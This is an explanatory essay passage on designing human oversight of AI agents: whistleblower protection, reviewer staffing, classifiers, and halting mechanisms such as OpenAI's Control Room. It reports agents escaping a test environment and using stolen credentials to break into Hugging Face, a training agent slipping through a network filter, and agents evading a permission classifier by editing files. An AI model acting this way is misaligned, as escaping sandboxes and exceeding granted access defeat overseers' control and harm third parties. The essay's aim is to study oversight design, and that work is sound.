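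Oil companies have a similar rule called stop-work authority, which allows anyone on a site to halt a dangerous job. Fear of punishment can make it useless. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people, its owner, Transocean, commissioned a survey of the crew. The US commission that investigated the disaster reported that 46% of those surveyed thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. American regulators later required offshore companies to let all personnel stop work when they face imminent danger "without fear of reprisal". Regulators can punish reprisals, but whether crews trust the rule will probably depend on what happens to the first person who stops a job unnecessarily.

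The AI Act's stop button lacks the two features that made Toyota's cord easy to use. Article 14 doesn't require a less disruptive first step, such as pausing one task while a colleague looks at it, and Article 26 doesn't oblige an overseer to stop a system she believes is faulty. An employee who has to shut down the whole service on her own initiative and then justify the lost business will understandably hesitate.

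### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

People who look for dangers in an AI company's models also depend on that company for their jobs. In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

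OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals on October 9, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers disagree. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak said he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be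 monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The researchers may have acted in good faith while doing their jobs and still have broken a rule about what they could share. OpenAI may also have enforced a genuine rule more harshly because their work was inconvenient. To tell, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and with whom, what the policy said, whether a manager had approved the sharing, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same. OpenAI has not published those details, perhaps for good reason, since explaining a leak can mean repeating it. Without them, its denial that safety was the motive is as hard to check as Balesni's belief that it was.

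The researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe, and the cautious choice is to have fewer.

A rule like Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive would not have settled the dispute by itself. It protects overseers when they exercise their functions, so the two sides would have argued over whether those functions included Korbak's communications with METR. The courier's right to written reasons, and the employer's burden of proving them, would have helped more, because OpenAI would have had to explain its reasons to a court, which it has not done publicly.

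## Designing an oversight position for AI agents

Even when the law strongly protects an overseer, her employer still decides what she reviews, what she sees on her screen and who judges her work. Experiments can guide some of these choices, but for others the employer has to rely on fieldwork, theory or guesswork.

Suppose the online shop now uses AI agents to change orders, send vouchers and write to suppliers, as well as to handle refunds. The agents propose 12,000 actions a day, and 1% of these, or 120, would harm a customer or the shop. The shop wants people to oversee the agents and has to work out what those people should do.

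### What people should review

The shop could have people approve every action. At 20 seconds each, 12,000 actions take about 67 hours. If one person can review for six hours a day, or about 1,080 actions, the shop needs about 11 people. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and a classifier blocked 89%. At those rates, the 11 reviewers would stop about 16 of the 120 harmful actions, and a classifier would stop about 107.

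The shop could also have people review plans. Suppose the agents group their actions into 600 plans a day, each with about 20 actions. One plan might be "refund everyone who bought the recalled kettle". At three minutes per plan, the reviews would take 30 hours a day, or five people.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Harmful actions stopped, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| People approve every action | 11 | About 16 |
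| A classifier checks every action | None | About 107 |
| A classifier checks every action, then people check what it allows | 11 | Fewer than one more than the classifier alone |
| A classifier checks every action, and people review plans | 5 | About 107, plus an unknown number up to 13 |

The third row uses another result from the experiment, in which people caught only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed.

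All of these rates come from one experiment on clearly dangerous programming commands, run by the company that sells the classifier. A wrong refund looks less alarming, so people and software might both catch a smaller share of them. The rate for people may also be too high for the shop's reviewers, who would pass 50 prompts within 17 minutes of starting work. Testers who had already answered that many blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the reviewers would stop six harmful actions a day.

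Nobody knows what share of bad plans reviewers catch. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, but nobody counted the bad plans they approved. Some harmful actions also come from plans that look sound.

Reviewing plans is still a better use of people's time than reviewing single actions. A person who knows the shop can tell whether it makes sense to refund everyone who bought a kettle, and one rejection stops 20 actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that approving every action is impossible once agents work through long chains of steps. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

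The shop should therefore let a classifier check individual actions and have people review plans. Those people should also audit a random sample of the actions that went through, because otherwise nobody would learn what the classifier and the plan reviewers both missed. The shop should also make someone responsible for the policies behind the plans and give them time to write them, because the people in Yan's experiment mostly chose to decide case by case when left to write their own rules.

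### Five characteristics of good oversight work

Reading 120 plans a day could still be dull enough that people stop paying attention. Faas and colleagues asked the 12 participants in their grading workshops what would make oversight better work. They then compared the answers with SMART, a model from organizational psychology that names five characteristics of good work:

- Stimulating work is varied and calls for skill. Participants found it tiring to recheck straightforward answers and more engaging to judge ambiguous ones.
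- Work that offers mastery lets people understand their role and see how well they are doing. One participant knew the task was oversight but slipped back into grading because the answers looked like the exams they used to grade.
- Autonomous work gives people some choice over when and how they do it. Participants were free to choose a method, but this frustrated them when they didn't know what they were responsible for.
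- Relational work connects people with colleagues and with those whom their decisions affect. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing students' oddest answers.
- Tolerable work has a manageable load and no conflicting duties. Some participants felt so responsible for the grades that they were willing to check them in their free time.

Faas and colleagues turned these characteristics into 12 points for designers to consider, such as how to show overseers the effect of their interventions. The points come from four workshops in which people drew interfaces on paper but did not test whether such interfaces help anyone catch errors. The later study of tutors applied several of the ideas, but the tutors still doubted that their reviews made a difference.

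Satisfying work and effective oversight can also conflict. One participant looked for students who had received too many points, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away. Another, who looked for students who had failed unfairly, enjoyed the work more. If the shop's overseers choose their own cases, they may prefer overturning wrong refusals to blocking wrong payments. The shop could assign the cases, some of them at random, and let the overseers choose the order in which they review them.

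Two of the four groups left out the "accept" button for individual tests because it tempted them to regrade everything. Leaving it out makes the role clearer, but then an unread test looks the same as one an overseer read and found correct. The shop would need another way to check whether its overseers were paying attention.

### Proposals for keeping overseers alert

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires, because people tire, lose practice and think less critically when software does much of the thinking.

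They also describe how tired overseers could make the agents worse. Suppose the shop trains its agents on plans that overseers approved. A tired overseer approves anything that reads smoothly, so the agents learn to write confident, simple plans that are easy to skim, and the next overseer has even less reason to look closely. The shop can reduce this risk by independently checking a sample of approvals before using any for training.

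Mitchell and colleagues list remedies in six groups. Theirs is a position paper, so they did not test any of them. The right-hand column gives the closest experimental evidence from other researchers:

| Group | Examples | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's, or say what would change their mind. | Tests of judging first have had mixed results. |
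| Decision design | Agents work within set limits, software checks what it can, and people review related actions together. | Classifiers caught most planted dangers, and better displays helped reviewers. Review in batches has no comparable test. |
| Behavioral monitoring | The employer plants errors and tracks review times and overrides. | Planted errors measure what people miss. It is less clear that they make people catch more. |
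| Training | Overseers practice without AI and learn which errors to expect. | Skilled programmers caught more defects, but the study was small and did not test training. |
| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts. | Testers caught less late in a session, but the experiment did not vary their breaks. |
| Role design | The employer picks experts, rewards scrutiny and keeps oversight away from people who gain from approval. | Recruiters paid to pick good performers passed on an AI's bias, but nobody compared them with recruiters paid to prevent it. |

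Two of the monitoring ideas are new and have not yet been tested in experiments. One is to track whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires.

Fatigue is probably not the main problem. If breaks and rotation kept the shop's 11 action reviewers as alert all day as Anthropic's testers were early in a session, the reviewers would stop about 20 harmful actions instead of 16. Loss of skill could matter more over several years.

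Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorize actions in a plan that is still unfolding. People may well learn an agent's typical mistakes, though experience with agents made no detectable difference in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

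They also admit that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to appraise them. Overseers would then have a reason to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. For example, an overseer who knows her manager checks review times can leave each plan open for three minutes without reading it.

### Information, feedback and appraisal

An overseer who sees only the agent's summary can't tell when the summary is wrong. Reviewers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved far fewer unsafe requests when they saw the full facts instead of a short description. The shop should show the overseer the customer's original message, the order records, the total cost and any step it cannot undo. This takes longer to read, which is one reason to allow three minutes per plan.

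Arranging for an overseer to learn how her decisions turned out is harder than it sounds. A customer may complain if she approves a bad plan, but probably nobody will tell her if she rejects a good one. A colleague could recheck a random sample of her approvals and rejections without knowing what she decided. She also needs a reply when she reports a faulty rule, because the product codes will stay wrong if her messages go to a team that no longer exists.

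The appraisal should not reward speed, as Cigna's monthly scorecard did, or agreement with a supervisor, as content moderators' audits do. Planted errors are a fairer standard because the correct answers are known, but a few of them can't measure one person's performance precisely. Suppose each of six overseers sees two planted errors a day, or 40 a month. If they catch half, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for the team's catch rate and about 15 for each individual's. The team's rate is precise enough to judge the design of the job, but the individual rates are too rough to decide anyone's pay.

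Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers should not benefit from approving the output they check. This is difficult for a programmer, who wants her own code finished. The shop can follow the recommendation by having overseers report to a head of risk instead of the manager whose refund queue they slow down. It should also employ overseers directly, since contractors who labeled data often had no way to tell the client that an instruction was wrong.

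Overseers need to keep deciding some claims themselves, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators and as the child welfare workers had done before their tool arrived. No experiment shows how much practice is enough, so an hour a day is a guess. The shop should expect pressure to cut that hour whenever the queue is long.

### Halting power outside any one reviewer

Detecting a problem is of little use if the mechanism for stopping the agent fails. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes such a failure on September 20, 2026. An agent in training found a gap in a network filter and used it to query a chatbot on the public internet. The monitoring system raised an alarm about 12 minutes after the first query got through, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, so employees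 had to end it manually, about two and a half hours after the alarm.

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and stopping jobs on its research computers. According to the company's *Control Room*, a model's output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a monitoring model examines another model's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, it raises an alarm or pauses the job by sending the job's ID to Control Room. When the job next requests computing power to produce more output, the system that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and denies the request if it doesn't. The denial can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because that system briefly stores earlier permissions.

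Control Room separates noticing a danger from having the power to stop it. Whoever raises the alarm doesn't need to find the right machine or persuade its owner. The job also needs fresh permission to continue, so if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the job stops. Safety doesn't depend entirely on an overseer who may be asleep, overruled or afraid for her job.

The difference in speed would matter at the shop. If its agents work around the clock, they propose about 500 actions an hour, or about five in 35 seconds and 1,250 in two and a half hours. At the usual rate, 12 or 13 of the 1,250 would be harmful, and a malfunctioning agent would probably do much worse.

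A central halt only helps if someone detects the problem, and if Control Room itself failed, every job that depends on it would be interrupted. Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research, and the company says it has other ways to shut down the models it offers to customers. Stan also reports that experts doubt a kill switch would be enough for large models, which run in data centers around the world that one company may not fully control. The shop's problem is easier because it only has to withdraw the agents' access to its payment and order systems, not switch off a model.

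### A specimen job description

The five-person estimate assumes that everyone reviews plans for six hours a day, which leaves two hours for breaks, practice and everything else. The example below uses six people, who each review 100 plans a day. That takes about five hours and leaves three for practice, follow-up and breaks.

Overseer of customer service agents (one of six)

- Purpose: The overseer finds and stops harmful plans, and reports faults in the rules that produce them. She does not approve individual actions.
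- Information: For each plan, she sees the customers' messages, the order records, the total cost and the steps that the shop cannot undo. She may open any record that the agent used.
- Power over cases: She may reject or change any plan without a second signature.
- Power over rules: She may impose a temporary limit on the agents for up to three working days. The policy manager must then keep, change or lift it, and give her the reason in writing.
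- Power to halt: She may immediately pause one agent or one type of action. Any two overseers, or one overseer and the engineer on duty, may cut off all agents. Only the head of risk may restart them. If the halt system fails, the agents stop.
- Workload limit: She reviews no more than 100 plans a day, in sessions of up to 30 minutes. Plans above that limit wait. The shop may not release them automatically.
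- Protected time: She spends one hour a day deciding claims without AI and one hour auditing past actions and following up on reports. Managers may not use this time to clear the queue.
- Planted test cases: Two of the plans she sees each day, on top of the 100, contain planted errors. She learns the results the same day. Managers see only the team's results and may not use them for pay or discipline.
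- Reporting line: She reports to the head of risk, whose pay does not depend on the speed or cost of refunds. She may also take a concern to the board. The shop may not penalize her for an override or a halt that she made in good faith, even if she was wrong.
- Revision of the post: Each quarter, the overseers audit 3,000 randomly chosen actions from one type of plan. If they find none that are harmful, the head of risk may replace full review of that type with random checks. If a later check finds a harmful action, full review resumes. Overseers move first to the agents' new tasks. If the shop still needs fewer of them, it gives six months' notice and offers them related jobs before it advertises those jobs elsewhere.

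The 30-minute sessions are based on Bainbridge's account of how quickly attention fails. The small pause before a full halt copies Toyota's assembly line, where a worker's pull on the cord doesn't stop production at once. The three-day limit and the notice period are judgment calls that no study supports.

The revision rule applies the principle, from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, that agents should earn greater autonomy by proving reliable. If careful auditors find nothing harmful in 3,000 randomly chosen actions, the shop can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful. At two minutes per action, the audit takes 100 hours a quarter, or about 15 minutes a day for each overseer. The result depends on the auditors' ability to recognize harm, so the shop should plant errors in the audit too, to test that ability.

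This rule prevents a manager from emptying the overseers' queue in an afternoon because the software seems to be doing well, though it doesn't make the job permanent. It also gives overseers less reason to hide evidence that the software has improved, since an honest audit leads first to different work rather than dismissal.

### Delay, wages and bad overrides

Suppose plans arrive evenly around the clock but the overseers work a single eight-hour shift. Two-thirds of the plans arrive when nobody is there and wait an average of eight hours for the next shift. Spreading six people over three shifts would shorten the wait but leave only two on duty at a time, with no cover for illness. The shop could let a plan go ahead before review if every step is reversible, and have people review it the next day.

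If each overseer costs the shop $300 a day, six cost $1,800. They can stop at most about 13 actions beyond the 107 that the classifier stops. If they stop four, the shop pays $450 for each one. That is too much if the typical harm is a mistaken $50 refund, but worth spending if it is a leaked home address. The overseers would be better value if they also got a bad rule corrected, since one change to the product codes could prevent forty wrong refusals every week.

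Bad overrides could cost more than the overseers' wages. About 590 of the 600 daily plans contain none of the harmful actions that the classifier would miss. If overseers wrongly reject 2% of those, they block about 12 plans a day, and with them around 240 actions, most of them harmless. Most bail judges made outcomes worse by overriding their algorithm, and the shop has no reason to assume its staff will do better, so someone should recheck a sample of rejections as well as approvals.

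Software that replaces reviewers also costs money. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That system reads the reasoning of very capable models, so an organization's classifier should need less. 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏* reports that when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it also stopped charging users for the classifier's extra computing.

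### Oversight by institutions

Green would object that the sample job description still asks too much of individuals. However carefully the shop writes it, the overseer can't redesign the agents and depends on people who can ignore her. On this view, the institution should have to show that both the system and the oversight work before it uses either, and should be accountable for the result.

AI companies have built some oversight of this kind. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is rewriting, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The group therefore has influence but not the final say, much like an overseer whose manager can overrule her.

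Outside assessors could be more independent than employees because they don't depend on the company for promotion, though they still depend on it for access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

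Institutions are better placed than individuals to change rules and stop systems, and the specimen assigns permanent rule changes and shutdowns to the policy manager and the head of risk. But institutions learn about many faults from people who see the cases. A board that meets four times a year won't notice that the agents have started treating kettles as gift cards. The strongest form of institutional oversight would keep a few people who see the cases and make someone else responsible for acting on what they find.

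### Automated checks in place of most reviewers

Based on the staffing figures alone, someone might question whether the shop should hire the six overseers. The classifier stops 107 harmful actions without them. It doesn't tire, and the shop could spend $1,800 a day on improving it or adding a second one. Programmers have already moved toward automated checks, and Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

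The shop could also make harmful actions impossible. Anthropic describes running an agent's tools in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. A sandbox is safe but takes a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability. A simple limit, such as no refund larger than the original payment, needs neither a classifier nor a reviewer.

The case for automation is strong for single actions, and the specimen follows it, but the case is weaker for actions that the software doesn't recognize as risky. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a test in which the permissions were ambiguous. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing files, which the system allowed. The shop would have the same problem if its classifier checked refunds but not an agent's changes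 to product codes.

In the same test, the classifier wrongly blocked 9.2% of harmless actions in low-risk tasks and 34.8% in high-risk ones. These figures are secondhand and come from unusually difficult cases; Anthropic found a rate of only 0.4% for ordinary actions. At 0.4%, the classifier would wrongly block about 48 of the shop's harmless actions a day, and at 9.2% about 1,100. If a person needs two minutes to sort out each one, the work would take less than two hours a day at the lower rate and about 36 hours, or six people's reviewing time, at the higher rate.

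Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has yet demonstrated the progress in alignment that would make human oversight unnecessary, though some people expect it. They add that training on human approval can't produce that progress if the approvals come from inattentive people. A future model could still need no overseer, but the shop should ask for evidence other than approvals, such as the random audit, before it concludes that it has such a model.

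### Systems that nobody should deploy yet

A company that cannot oversee a system well enough can also choose not to use it. Mitchell and Ghosh have made a broader version of this argument before, in a 2025 paper with two colleagues, *Fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed*. In the staffing example, 13 harmful actions a day, or more than 4,700 a year, get past the classifier, and nobody knows how many of them plan reviewers would catch. If each one released a patient's medical record, designing the oversight job well would not make the system acceptable.

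Developers have accepted part of this argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, written in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and admits that it is hard to meet for AI. Stan reports, however, that the company decided not to resume training the model that had reached the outside chatbot.

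Refusing to deploy agents also has a downside, because customers keep the service they had before. If the shop's human clerks made 200 harmful mistakes a day, agents that made 13 would be an improvement, even with imperfect oversight. The comparison is less favorable to the agents when their mistakes are larger, harder to reverse or all caused by the same faulty rule, which can affect thousands of customers before anyone notices.

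The shop could decide separately for each type of action whether the agents may act on their own. It would first run the agents without carrying out their plans, plant errors in those plans and measure how many the classifier and the overseers catch together. It could then let the agents issue vouchers and small refunds, where it can afford the remaining mistakes, and keep people in charge of closing customers' accounts until a later trial gives better results.
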